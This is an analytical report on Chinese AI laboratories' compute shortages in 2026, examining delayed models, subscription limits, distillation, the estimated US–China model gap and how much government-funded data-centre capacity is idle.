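Merging the two projects would not have been that simple, however. Meituan says it used Chinese chips, while DeepSeek's pre-training probably ran on Nvidia's, and engineers can't easily combine the two kinds in one training run. Separate companies also try different designs, some of which fail, and a single national project might have backed the wrong one. Liang also has an interest in consolidation, because DeepSeek would expect to be among the three or four survivors. DeepSeek already reduces the waste by publishing its models and methods. For example, the Shenzhen engineers who adapted V4-Pro to planning problems did not have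 to repeat its pre-training.

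## Checking what other laboratories delayed, shrank or gave up

Liang had his own reasons for blaming hardware, so his account needs checking against what other laboratories did. The evidence varies greatly in quality. Some comes from company announcements or executives' answers to shareholders, and some from unnamed people who spoke to a reporter.

### Chips that went to customers

In January 2026 Lin Junyang, the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources", while OpenAI was putting a massive amount of compute into research (Business Today, *‘Stretched thin’*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). He also said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). He did not break down Alibaba's own use.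 Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it has more customers to serve than a company that only makes models.

Alibaba lost research time to the chip shortage, while Tencent gave up cloud revenue by keeping AI chips for its own use instead of renting them out. Tencent said in 2025 that the shortage was holding back its cloud business for this reason, as The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* recalls.

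The start-ups had to turn customers away. Zhipu released GLM-5 on 12 February 2026 and couldn't add servers fast enough for the traffic. It gave the model to subscribers on its most expensive coding plan first, then to those on the middle plan, whose use it sometimes limited at busy hours. Customers on the cheapest plan waited until after the Spring Festival holiday. Zhipu apologised on 21 February and offered refunds, according to UDN's *陸AI大模型智譜就GLM Coding Plan出問題致歉 並推補償方案*. It had raised prices by 30% in China and by more than 100% abroad, and the new plans still sold out.

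Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers on 19 July, a few days after it released Kimi K3. "Our GPUs are feeling it", the company wrote in a statement quoted by The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) also quotes its promise that "all available computing resources" would go to existing subscribers. Moonshot was probably talking only about the chips it uses to serve customers, although read literally, the promise means that it had stopped all training.

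Zhipu reopened its coding plan to new subscribers on 31 July, after adding capacity. 吕 (2026), in *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅*, reports that the company has also established a data centre of about 1 gigawatt that uses only Chinese chips. That is almost six times the present capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus, so the figure is more likely the planned capacity than the capacity running in July. Prices kept rising, and by September the middle plan cost 538 yuan a month, up from 149, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*, although it came with a newer model.

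### What slipped after the November rule

The warnings about training came later, when Washington restricted the renting of advanced chips abroad. On 18 November Martin Lau said the rule would probably slow development of Tencent's next model. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* reports that Tencent believes companies can now get less of the advanced compute they need, no matter when they began renting or building abroad.

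Tencent expected no such damage to its cloud revenue because its cloud business mainly runs inference, which its models could do on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. That number may not be so small, because Tencent's office agent, WorkBuddy, processes more than 100 trillion tokens a day. At the rates Cunningham estimated for DeepSeek's V4-Flash, that would take about 95,000 to 145,000 Ascends. Tencent would need far fewer if much of the traffic is repeated text that its servers don't have to process again.

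A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that Alibaba might lower its target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and that compute would probably be scarcest in 2027 and 2028, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支*. He said that Alibaba was already training the next generation of Qwen on chips from its subsidiary T-Head and would train mainly on them in 2027 and 2028, but he didn't specify whether this included pre-training. He did not announce a delay to any model. Alibaba has a reason to praise the chips, since T-Head had just filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in Hong Kong, as The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports.

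The reports of actual delays rest on anonymous sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November, says that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design made GLM-5.4 as good as models three or four times its size.

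Chips explain at most part of GLM-5.5's delay. One of Reuters' sources said the model was late partly because American companies had become better at stopping distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, too late to explain much of the missed November release. The same source expected the rule to delay the model further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

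Moonshot's possible delay is more directly linked to chips. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, the next major model would arrive in January 2027, but a person with knowledge of the company's operations told Reuters that K4 might not be ready until the middle of 2027. Moonshot expects 12 months or more between releases if it loses all its overseas compute, because capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall.

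Moonshot had also cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information. At SemiAnalysis' estimate of $2.31 an hour for a GB300, $150 million would buy at most 65 million chip-hours. Cunningham's estimate for K3's final training run comes to about 6 million. Even if that run used only a fifth of the K3 programme's chip-hours, the whole programme would have needed about 30 million, so the cancelled deal could have covered one of that size.

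### ByteDance abroad, and the risk of renting

ByteDance had the largest known plans for overseas training. In *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, Jacobs cites a Financial Times report in which unnamed sources described a steady shift of training to Singapore and Malaysia since April 2025. Alibaba and ByteDance were doing part of the training for their newest language models there. DeepSeek was the exception, because it had bought enough Nvidia chips to train in China.

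In March 2026 The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, citing The Wall Street Journal, described a plan for about 36,000 B200 chips. Their combined peak speed equals about 82,000 H100e, as much as Epoch AI's estimate for the whole Horinger campus. ByteDance wanted them for research and for serving customers outside China. It also rented more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through a Singapore subsidiary, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). Even the Norwegian cluster is about six times the size at which the November rule requires a licence.

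What ByteDance trains in China is less clear. According to sources cited in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026), the company raised its planned spending for 2026 by at least 25% and gave Chinese chips a larger share. But it could be using those chips mainly for inference.

The rule has already disrupted ByteDance's plans. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve the company, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. ByteDance may therefore lose more chips than any start-up. But it has data centres, H200s and Chinese chips in China. A company that owns chips can move inference to the weaker ones and keep the best for training, as Tencent does.

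Moonshot rents the compute for its training and prefers overseas providers. If a provider abroad withdraws, Moonshot has to look for compute in China, where the large cloud companies are also its competitors. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told The Straits Times that Moonshot and MiniMax were the most vulnerable for this reason. A competitor may keep scarce chips for itself, as Tencent decided to do in 2025.

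Buying a cluster of 50,000 Huawei chips, as many chips as Meituan says it used for LongCat-2.0, would cost a start-up like Moonshot about $1 billion. It would need about 130 of Huawei's CloudMatrix384 systems, which have 384 chips each. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research puts their price at $8 million each. Moonshot would also have to adapt its training software to Huawei's chips. Reuters' sources said that the company was looking for compute in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers.

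### What can replace compute

Chinese laboratories can save compute by using fewer parameters for each token, calculating with lower-precision numbers or learning from another developer's model. Epoch AI points out that a saving narrows the gap only if it helps the laboratory with less compute more than it helps the leader. If both laboratories become twice as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute is still tenfold.

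Because Kimi K3 is sparse, training it takes about one twenty-seventh of the arithmetic needed for a model of the same size with every parameter active. The fully active model would probably be better, so the real saving is smaller. K3's inactive parameters also take up memory when the model serves users. Mozilla recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

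Using fewer bits per number reduces that burden. Moonshot publishes K3 in a format that stores most parameters in about 4 bits each, so the model takes 1.56 terabytes instead of the 5.6 it would need at 16 bits. Lower precision can speed up training too, but Nvidia's customers benefit at least as much as Huawei's. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs 2,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, twice its 8-bit speed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* puts Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 50,000 trillion operations per second for inference.

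Distillation helps followers more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to copy. It saves followers compute mainly on reinforcement learning. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, its developer has to generate about a hundred answers to get one worth learning from, while a rival can ask the finished model and get a good answer almost every time. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

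The method clearly works on small models. In the same article, one small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from the company's own strongest model. It is harder to measure what Chinese laboratories gained from American models. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Even at an assumed 5,000 tokens each, the messages would total 0.9 trillion tokens, less than 3% of the text used to pre-train LongCat-2.0. They could not replace pre-training, but they could save a great deal of work in post-training.

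Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more cautious, arguing that distillation helps a lot with some skills, especially where a laboratory has no training process of its own, and only a little with others. Much distillation only cleans up existing data. Moonshot denies that K3 owes its performance to distillation and credits changes in the model's design.

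A shortage of chips can push a laboratory towards copying. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that some laboratories distilled Claude because they lacked chips and good data. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he thought that copying would help a laboratory catch up with its rivals but make it hard to overtake them.

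### How far behind the models are

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about four months to nine. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla, using data up to 1 September, estimated 4.4 months. By late November, Tom's Hardware was citing Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests.

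These estimates measure different things. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compared open and closed models from any country by the length of the tasks they could complete. Epoch compared Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The estimates also depend on when they were made, because the gap shrinks when a strong Chinese model appears and then grows by a month every month until the next one. Mozilla's estimate came soon after K3's release, so some of the apparent widening since September may only reflect the passage of time.

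On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late November and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. In September, Mozilla found a gap of only three points between closed and open models, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, so the figures are not comparable. Tom's Hardware's "up to nine months" is a projection of what stronger barriers to distillation might do, with no published calculation to support it.

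The best current estimate of the gap between released models is therefore six to seven months. The true gap may be larger. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, warned in January that American companies had many models they had not released.

### From a 16-fold advantage to a 13-month lead

The Institute for Progress has estimated how large the gap would be if compute alone decided it. In its estimate, a 16-fold American advantage implies a lead of about 13 months, and distillation recovers about half of that. A simple formula reproduces the conversion:

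lead in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a leader used four times as much hardware each year and its methods became 3.25 times as efficient, its effective compute would grow 13-fold a year. A rival with a sixteenth as much effective compute, growing at the same rate, would need 13 months to reach the leader's present level. These growth rates are only an illustration, but the two published numbers are consistent only if combined growth is close to 13-fold a year.

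At this growth rate, each doubling of the American compute advantage adds only about three months to the lead. Lin's range of a 10- to 100-fold advantage would imply a lead of 11 to 22 months.

One pair of models supports the 16-fold ratio. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate it labels speculative, and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at 4.2 × 10²⁴, which gives a ratio of 15.7. K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5 and scored 145 on Epoch's capability index, against GPT-5's 150. It came fairly close with far less compute, as one would expect if followers have other ways to catch up.

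ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives similar figures, with a gap of six to seven months now and 13 to 14 if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones. But it attributes the difference to more than distillation. A follower can also read about methods that worked, buy the same training exercises more cheaply or steal secrets. If the Institute for Progress got its figure of one half by subtracting the measured gap from the predicted one, it counted all of these as distillation, along with any advantage in Chinese engineering.

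Anthropic says its new defences have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it doubts that this will last. If distillation narrows the gap by six months, the gap should widen. But the chip rule came in the same autumn and could also widen it, so the next few months will not settle which explanation is right.

### Whether the chips are to blame

American laboratories ration compute too. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was out of GPUs, and only subscribers to its most expensive plan got the model immediately. He promised tens of thousands more chips the following week. Zhipu similarly limited access to GLM-5, but it was still restricting subscriptions months later. Limits are ordinary after a popular release, so how long they last is better evidence of a shortage than the fact that they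 were imposed.

Chinese companies also have less money. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and Brookings says the industry is limited by capital as well as compute. Alibaba's possible retreat from 20 gigawatts could be due to a shortage of either capital or compute. The company spent 34 billion yuan more than it took in during the September quarter.

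Tencent expects its next model to take longer, which is harder to explain by a lack of money. It invested 166 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* reports that free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter and would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for compute. Tencent therefore made about 86 billion yuan of these payments in one quarter.

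Some companies gave up training for reasons other than a lack of chips. Many of the 144 firms registered in 2024 to develop large models have stopped large-scale training, and DeepSeek's success is the usual explanation. A firm that can download a strong model for free has little reason to pay to train a weaker one. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at the January conference that Chinese laboratories also lacked the willingness to take risks on new ideas. Anthropic argues that a lack of compute holds these laboratories back, but it competes with them and wants tighter export controls.

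| Date | What changed | Source | Other likely cause | Evidence of a chip limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Alibaba's customers take most of its compute | Named executive | Priority for cloud sales | Moderate |
| February 2026 | Zhipu staggers access to GLM-5 | Company statement | Sudden demand | Weak |
| July 2026 | Moonshot closes new subscriptions | Company statement | Sudden demand | Weak |
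| 18 November 2026 | Tencent expects a slower next model | Named executive | None obvious | Strong, but a forecast |
| 19 November 2026 | Alibaba may lower its 20-gigawatt target | Named executive | Negative cash flow | Moderate |
| November 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is late | Two anonymous sources | Barriers to distillation | Weak so far |
| November 2026 | Moonshot's K4 may slip to mid-2027 | Anonymous source | Barriers to distillation | Strong if the source is right |
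| November 2026 | New Chinese models will slow "significantly" | Analyst's guess (Ho) | Not specified | Weak |

The evidence that chips are the limit is strongest for Tencent and Moonshot. Tencent's warning comes from a named executive at a company with plenty of money. The Moonshot account comes from an unnamed source, but it describes a specific purchase that the company arranged and then cancelled. The same source said that Chinese data centres could not replace what Moonshot would lose abroad.

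## Measuring how much government-bought compute is idle

If data centres inside China could not replace what Moonshot would lose abroad, the number of spare chips in public computing centres matters. Nobody appears to have published that number. Chinese ministries and research institutes report how much computing power the country has installed, and a few cities announce that a particular centre is busy, but none of them gives the share of publicly bought accelerators in use. Newspapers repeat percentages that cover more than these accelerators, and several of those figures changed meaning as one outlet copied another.

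### "Up to 80%" of new capacity

The highest figure became widely known through an article on China's unused AI data centres that MIT Technology Review (2025) published on 26 March 2025. The article cited two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, for the claim that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. This figure is a maximum rather than an average, covers only new capacity, and combines publicly and privately funded centres.

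The claim also leaves "unused" undefined. The imaginary centre from the first section has room for 10,000 chips. It is 20% unused if the owner counts empty racks, and 50% unused if the owner counts installed chips that nobody has rented. Counting every place without a busy chip gives 76%, which is close to the famous figure, even though tenants have rented half of the installed chips.

Retellings broadened the claim further. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* still applied the 80% figure to new data-centre capacity, but Zuhair's *Has the AI data center bubble popped in China* applied it to all of China's AI computing resources, which would include the chips that Alibaba and Tencent were running for their own customers.

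The interviews in MIT Technology Review are better evidence than the percentage it took from another source. Xiao Li, a former property contractor who manages data-centre projects, remembered when traders boasted about their Nvidia shipments and a single H100 could sell for 200,000 yuan on the black market. By March 2025, two projects he knew of were selling surplus GPUs because investors expected poor returns. He said everyone seemed to be selling and few were buying. So some advanced chips were spare that spring. But this is one manager's account of two projects, and because they depended on investors, they probably had some private money in them.

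Complaints about idle AI servers go back to at least late 2023. Light Reading's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) mentions a report from that time by AI Technology Review that described idle servers and the closure of some centres. In April 2024 Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, which belongs to China's state planning commission, still spoke of a glut as something that might happen if local governments built too much too early. By October 2024 Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, said that some government-backed companies had built data centres that now sat idle. The Star quotes both of them. Fang did refer to public centres, but she gave no number of chips and did not separate AI centres from ordinary ones.

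### Data centres running at 20 to 30%

The other well-known estimate, utilisation of around 20 to 30%, comes from four unnamed sources in a Reuters report of 25 July 2025, carried by Malay Mail (2025). The report is mainly about centres that local governments had backed, so its estimate is closer to a measure of public compute than the 80% claim is. It doesn't specify whether the sources meant filled racks, rented chips or busy chips.

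The 20 to 30% range could be mediocre or very poor, depending on whether it measures chips in use or chips rented. If it is the share of chips busy at an average moment, the centres were doing only a little worse than Boston University, where about 32% of GPU capacity was in use, and about as well as ChinaTalk assumes for China's whole fleet. If it is the share rented, and tenants used the chips for 60% of the time they paid for, only 12 to 18% of the chips were busy.

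It is also unclear how many of these centres had AI chips. An engineer at CAICT told a conference in June 2025 that the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. The China Communications Industry Association, cited by MIT Technology Review, counted at least 150 AI data centres in operation at the end of 2024. On those numbers, about 2% of centres were AI centres. If the ordinary centres averaged 25% utilisation, the average for all 7,000 would be 24.5% with every AI centre idle and 26.6% with every one fully used, so the reported range would fit either case.

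An average weighted by size would depend more on the AI centres, but Reuters doesn't explain how its sources made their estimates. It reports that many of the centres use Nvidia's chips or Chinese ones such as Huawei's Ascend, so the range can't describe ordinary servers alone. TechRadar's *Like with EV, China could flood its market* nevertheless described the story as being about surplus central processors.

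The Strategist repeated the range in August 2026, this time for "some western data centres". The article offers no new measurement, so it is not evidence that utilisation was still that low in 2026. It contrasts the range with an official goal, which it describes both as a 60% increase in utilisation and as utilisation above 60%. Under the first description, a centre that started at 30% would meet the goal by reaching 48%. If the goal refers to filled racks, as another target in the same plan does, it is a poor guide to how busy the chips should be.

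### Projects announced, finished and cancelled

KZ Consulting, another of MIT Technology Review's sources, counted more than 500 AI data-centre projects announced in 2023 and 2024. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* put all 500 in 2023, which makes the boom look twice as fast. Subtracting the industry association's 150 running centres leaves about 350 projects. These cannot all be counted as idle centres, because some existed only on paper and had no chips, and others were still under construction.

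Other counts differ because they use different criteria for which centres to include. CCID Consulting, a government-backed think tank, counted more than 250 centres that were finished or under construction in June 2024, according to The Star. None of these counts measures occupancy.

Reuters found better evidence on public money in government procurement documents. It counted 11 cancelled data-centre projects in 2023 and more than 100 over the following 18 months. (Developing Telecoms shortened the 18 months to "last year".) The same documents show that public spending on computing centres grew even faster:

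| | 2023 | January 2024 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State investment | more than 2.4 billion yuan | 37.1 billion yuan |
| Cancelled projects | 11 | more than 100 |
| Cancellations per billion yuan | about 4.6 | about 2.7 |

Local governments would have had to cancel about 170 projects to match the 2023 rate. The exact number behind "more than 100" could change the comparison, but cancellations do not seem to have become more common relative to spending. Cancellations also reduce a glut, because a cancelled centre does not buy chips.

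The spending total gives a rough idea of how many idle chips there could be. The documents show about 39.5 billion yuan of spending from 2023 to mid-2025. An H100 cost up to 200,000 yuan on the black market, and Ascend 910Cs with the same total peak speed cost about 180,000 at the price quoted earlier for Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system. If all the money had gone on chips, it would have bought roughly 200,000 H100e. If 70 to 80% of these were idle, the idle chips would amount to 140,000 to 160,000 H100e, or 5 to 6% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated for China in April 2026.

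This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It ignores the cost of buildings, networks and cooling, which biases it upward. Reuters' search stops in mid-2025 and may have missed purchases by state telecom operators and companies owned by local governments, which would bias it downward. The estimate is still a useful check on claims that public centres hold most of China's computing power in reserve. That much computing power would be a large amount for one laboratory, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus, but the chips are scattered and of several makes.

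### What individual cities and operators report

CAICT's November 2025 report on AI computing centres comes closest to an official admission of idle capacity. It says that use varies widely between centres and that those built by local governments or state-owned investment companies most need to deliver more value. It gives no national utilisation rate. CAICT is part of the industry ministry's system, which has promoted these centres, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

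The same report describes two public centres that are nearly full. Ningbo's centre, which combines AI computing with scientific supercomputing, has had a usage rate above 80% since it opened in January 2023 and has more than 40 organisations as users. A small centre at Lichuan passed an 80% "fill rate" three months after launch, mainly by running finished models such as DeepSeek's for local tourism, schools and government offices. Both figures seem to come from the operators, and CAICT chose Lichuan as a model case. CAICT doesn't define either rate. It also doesn't say how many chips the centres have, which matters because a centre with a few hundred chips can reach 80% with two or three heavy users.

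The data for Wuxi are unusual because they show how much customers spent. The city's computing platform combines 20 centres totalling 3,555 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), or about 3,600 H100e if the figure is for 16-bit numbers. By the time of CAICT's report, the platform had served 17 companies and closed deals worth 23.99 million yuan. In early 2025 an H100 rented for about 9,400 yuan per month, so that sum would pay for about 210 H100s for a year, or 6% of the pool.

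The 6% shows how small a part of the centres' business the platform was. A city can announce thousands of petaflops "connected" to a platform even if customers buy very little through it. The figure is not an occupancy rate, because the centres can also rent to customers directly, and cheaper Chinese chips would give those customers more computing power for the same money.

The available sources on China Mobile's data centre in Harbin, a very large public site, show how many chips it has and their probable type, but not how many are busy. The centre has 18,000 Chinese-made GPUs, according to The Star, and a capacity of 6.93 exaflops, according to CAICT. That is 385 trillion operations per second for each card. Blablová and Rahman list Huawei's Ascend 910B at 376 trillion, so the cards are probably 910Bs or something very similar. CAICT calls the centre's operation efficient but gives no occupancy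 figure.

Free or discounted computing time is often a sign of weak demand, but the size of a city's voucher budget is a poor measure of how much of its compute is idle. Sixth Tone mentions a new centre in Zhengzhou that was reportedly giving vouchers to local technology companies, and Tom's Hardware reports that some centres with voucher schemes remained underused. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for computing vouchers, according to Lian (2026). The city has 125,000 petaflops installed, 96% of it for AI. At the early 2025 rent, the voucher budget would rent about 440 H100s for a year, equivalent to 0.4% of the city's AI capacity.

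Audit reports should be a good source, since auditors look for unused public assets. In August 2026 Shenzhen's audit bureau (2026) reported idle software systems, empty government properties and neglected parks. It was thorough enough to find that residents used 471 of the city's 821 social-security terminals less than twice a day, but it did not mention computing centres. Shenzhen is a rich city with many AI companies, so its centres may be busy, or the bureau may not have checked them that year. An audit from Gansu or Guizhou would be more informative.

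The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner, probably has the best data, but it does not appear to have published any utilisation figures. It began a nationwide assessment of data centres early in 2025, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that it planned to require a purchase agreement and a minimum utilisation rate before approving new projects. To enforce such a rule, the NDRC would have to define utilisation and collect figures from each centre.

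### What rents and prices show

Rents come from actual deals, so they are a better guide to the whole market than anonymous estimates of utilisation. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell from a peak of 180,000 yuan to 75,000 by early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The fall is strong evidence of spare capacity in one of the chips best suited to training, although it doesn't show who owned the servers.

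The fall in rents also raised the share of servers a centre had to rent out to break even. Light Reading cites an estimate that a centre with 1,250 AI servers could cost up to 1 billion yuan a year to run, mostly for power and depreciation. That is up to about 67,000 yuan per server per month. At that cost, the centre would break even with 37% of its servers rented at the peak price of 180,000 yuan a month, but would need 89% at 75,000 yuan. A centre with 20 to 30% of its servers rented would lose money at either price.

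Some owners closed their centres completely because the rent from a few tenants did not cover electricity and maintenance. Low utilisation is therefore partly self-reinforcing, since a centre that could rent out a quarter of its servers may end up renting out none.

By autumn 2026, the price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year to 6 million yuan. At the old H100 rent of 75,000 yuan a month, a buyer would need more than six and a half years to recover that, even if the server were always rented and electricity were free. An H200 has more memory than an H100 and would earn somewhat more, but not enough to explain the price. Buyers must expect much higher rents or plan to use the chips themselves. Comparable rents for late 2026 do not seem to be public.

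### Whether the glut has ended

Demand for inference has grown enormously since the building boom. China's AI services processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to official data in CAICT's April 2026 report. At the speeds Cunningham estimates for DeepSeek's V4-Flash, roughly 100 to 150 Ascends could have processed all of China's tokens in early 2024. By March 2026 it would have taken 130,000 to 200,000, and several times as many with a larger model such as V4-Pro. The less efficient models of 2024 would have needed more chips, but local governments were clearly planning their centres when there was almost no demand for inference.

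Installed capacity also grew quickly. CAICT put China's AI computing power at 788 exaflops in June 2025. The National Data Administration's figure for the end of that year was 1,590, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and Pogled.info gives 2,592 for September 2026. If 80% of the June 2025 capacity was idle and has stayed idle, it would make up only about a quarter of the September 2026 total. The share would be about half if the later total used 8-bit speeds, because CAICT counted at 16 bits. The old percentages therefore can't describe today's stock, even if nothing improved at the centres they covered.

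Electricity use is another sign that many of the newer machines are in use. People's Daily's *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群* (2026), citing a National Energy Administration report, says that data centres' electricity use at the eight national computing hubs grew by about 39.5% a year over the past three years. In the Inner Mongolia hub, growth averaged 66.5% a year, which would more than quadruple electricity use over three years. These figures can't give an occupancy rate, because idle servers also draw some power and private data centres are included. But electricity use would be unlikely to grow that fast if most of the new data centres in Inner Mongolia were switched off.

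Meanwhile, new chips became hard to buy. Amanda Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* on 28 August that the 910C had sold out and that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200s. The newer 950DT was also scarce, and 聯合新聞網 reported delivery dates in late 2027. In June Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal (2026) that the company had never had quite enough computing infrastructure and that chip supply was limiting the use of its models.

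These reports are about buying chips, so they don't show that the chips already in public centres are busy. A laboratory may queue for 950DTs while a county's 910Bs sit idle, if the older cards are no use to it.

Chips were also scarce and idle at the same time before 2026. Tencent invested 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, only 3% more than the year before and less than it had planned. Martin Lau explained that the company had wanted more GPUs but for a long time could not get them. That same year, Xiao Li saw traders who could not sell the GPUs they had. Both accounts can be true, because a listed company that needs tens of thousands of legally imported chips can't easily meet that need by buying smuggled ones a few dozen at a time.

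CAICT wrote in its September 2025 report, *算力经济发展研究报告（2025年）*, that the gap between demand and supply kept widening, and in November it found that local governments' centres were underused. In June 2026 Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, still described temporary shortages alongside long-term idleness. Dagong gave no percentage, but it rates companies that borrow to build such projects, so it has reason to track whether the projects make money.

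No utilisation rate for public AI centres appears to exist for the second half of 2026. Prices are strong enough evidence to conclude that the general glut of advanced Nvidia chips is over. Some public centres are probably still underused, because Dagong's statement is recent and higher H200 prices do not by themselves bring customers to a remote centre with older cards. The number of chips in those centres is unknown, and applying the 2025 percentages to the present stock would be a guess.

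| Figure | Date | What it measured | Source quality | What it permits one to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% in use | 2024 | Central processors on privately held servers | Moderate: State Information Centre, quoted in The Star | Nothing about AI chips or public centres |
| More than 500 projects announced, at least 150 running | End of 2024 | AI data-centre projects, public and private | Moderate: separate counts by a consultancy (500) and an industry association (150), quoted in the press | The boom was large; no idle rate |
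| Up to 80% unused | March 2025 | New computing resources, public and private; "unused" not defined | Weak: Chinese media, quoted by MIT Technology Review | Some new centres were mostly empty |
| H100 server rent down from 180,000 to 75,000 yuan a month | Early 2025 | Rents for advanced Nvidia chips, any owner | Moderate: press report of market prices | Advanced chips were in surplus at that time |
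| 20 to 30% utilisation | July 2025 | Mainly government-backed centres; chip type and meaning of utilisation not given | Weak to moderate: four anonymous estimates, Malay Mail | Public centres had much spare capacity; not how many AI chips |
| More than 100 cancellations, against 11 | 2023 to mid-2025 | Data-centre projects in government procurement records | Good: Reuters' review of documents | Local governments dropped more projects; no idle chips |
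| Use "varies widely" | November 2025 | AI centres, especially those of local governments | Good, but without a number: CAICT | Public AI centres had a real problem with underuse |
| Above 80% at Ningbo and Lichuan | 2025 | Two public centres; number of chips not given | Weak to moderate: apparently operators' figures, in CAICT | Not every public centre is idle |
| Shortage and idleness together | June 2026 | Computing supply in general | Moderate, but without a number: Dagong Credit | Idleness probably continued into 2026 |
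| 20 to 30% utilisation | August 2026 | "Some western data centres" of any kind | Weak: The Strategist, without a new measurement | Nothing about 2026 |
| Ascend 910C sold out | August 2026 | New chips for sale | Moderate: trade press, Amanda Liang | New chips were scarce; nothing about installed ones |
| H200 server price tripled in a year | October 2026 | Purchase price of advanced Nvidia chips | Moderate: one of Reuters' sources, in CNA | The surplus of advanced Nvidia chips had ended |

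## Finding why public chips sit idle and whether they could train models

An idle chip helps a laboratory only if taking it over removes the reason it was idle. A chip that is idle because its owner has no sales staff could be used in a training run next month, but taking over a chip doesn't help if the maker's software can't run the laboratory's model. Public computing centres have both problems, though several of the causes have weakened since the boom of 2023 and 2024.

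### Rewards for building

Local officials benefited from building data centres whether or not customers used them. New centres raised a region's output and an official's standing, so local governments offered builders subsidies, tax benefits, lower rents and help with housing, according to The Strategist. Shaanxi built 22 large data centres although Beijing had not chosen the province as a computing hub, because it hoped to become one later. Guizhou, which Beijing did choose, has not made a profit on its centres. A project manager at a server supplier told Reuters, in a report carried by Malay Mail, that investors expected government bodies and state-owned firms to buy the computing power.

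Changing how builders are rewarded can prevent more empty centres. Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia, now rewards builders only when they have found clients and installed the equipment, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). This does not bring into use the chips that other cities have already bought.

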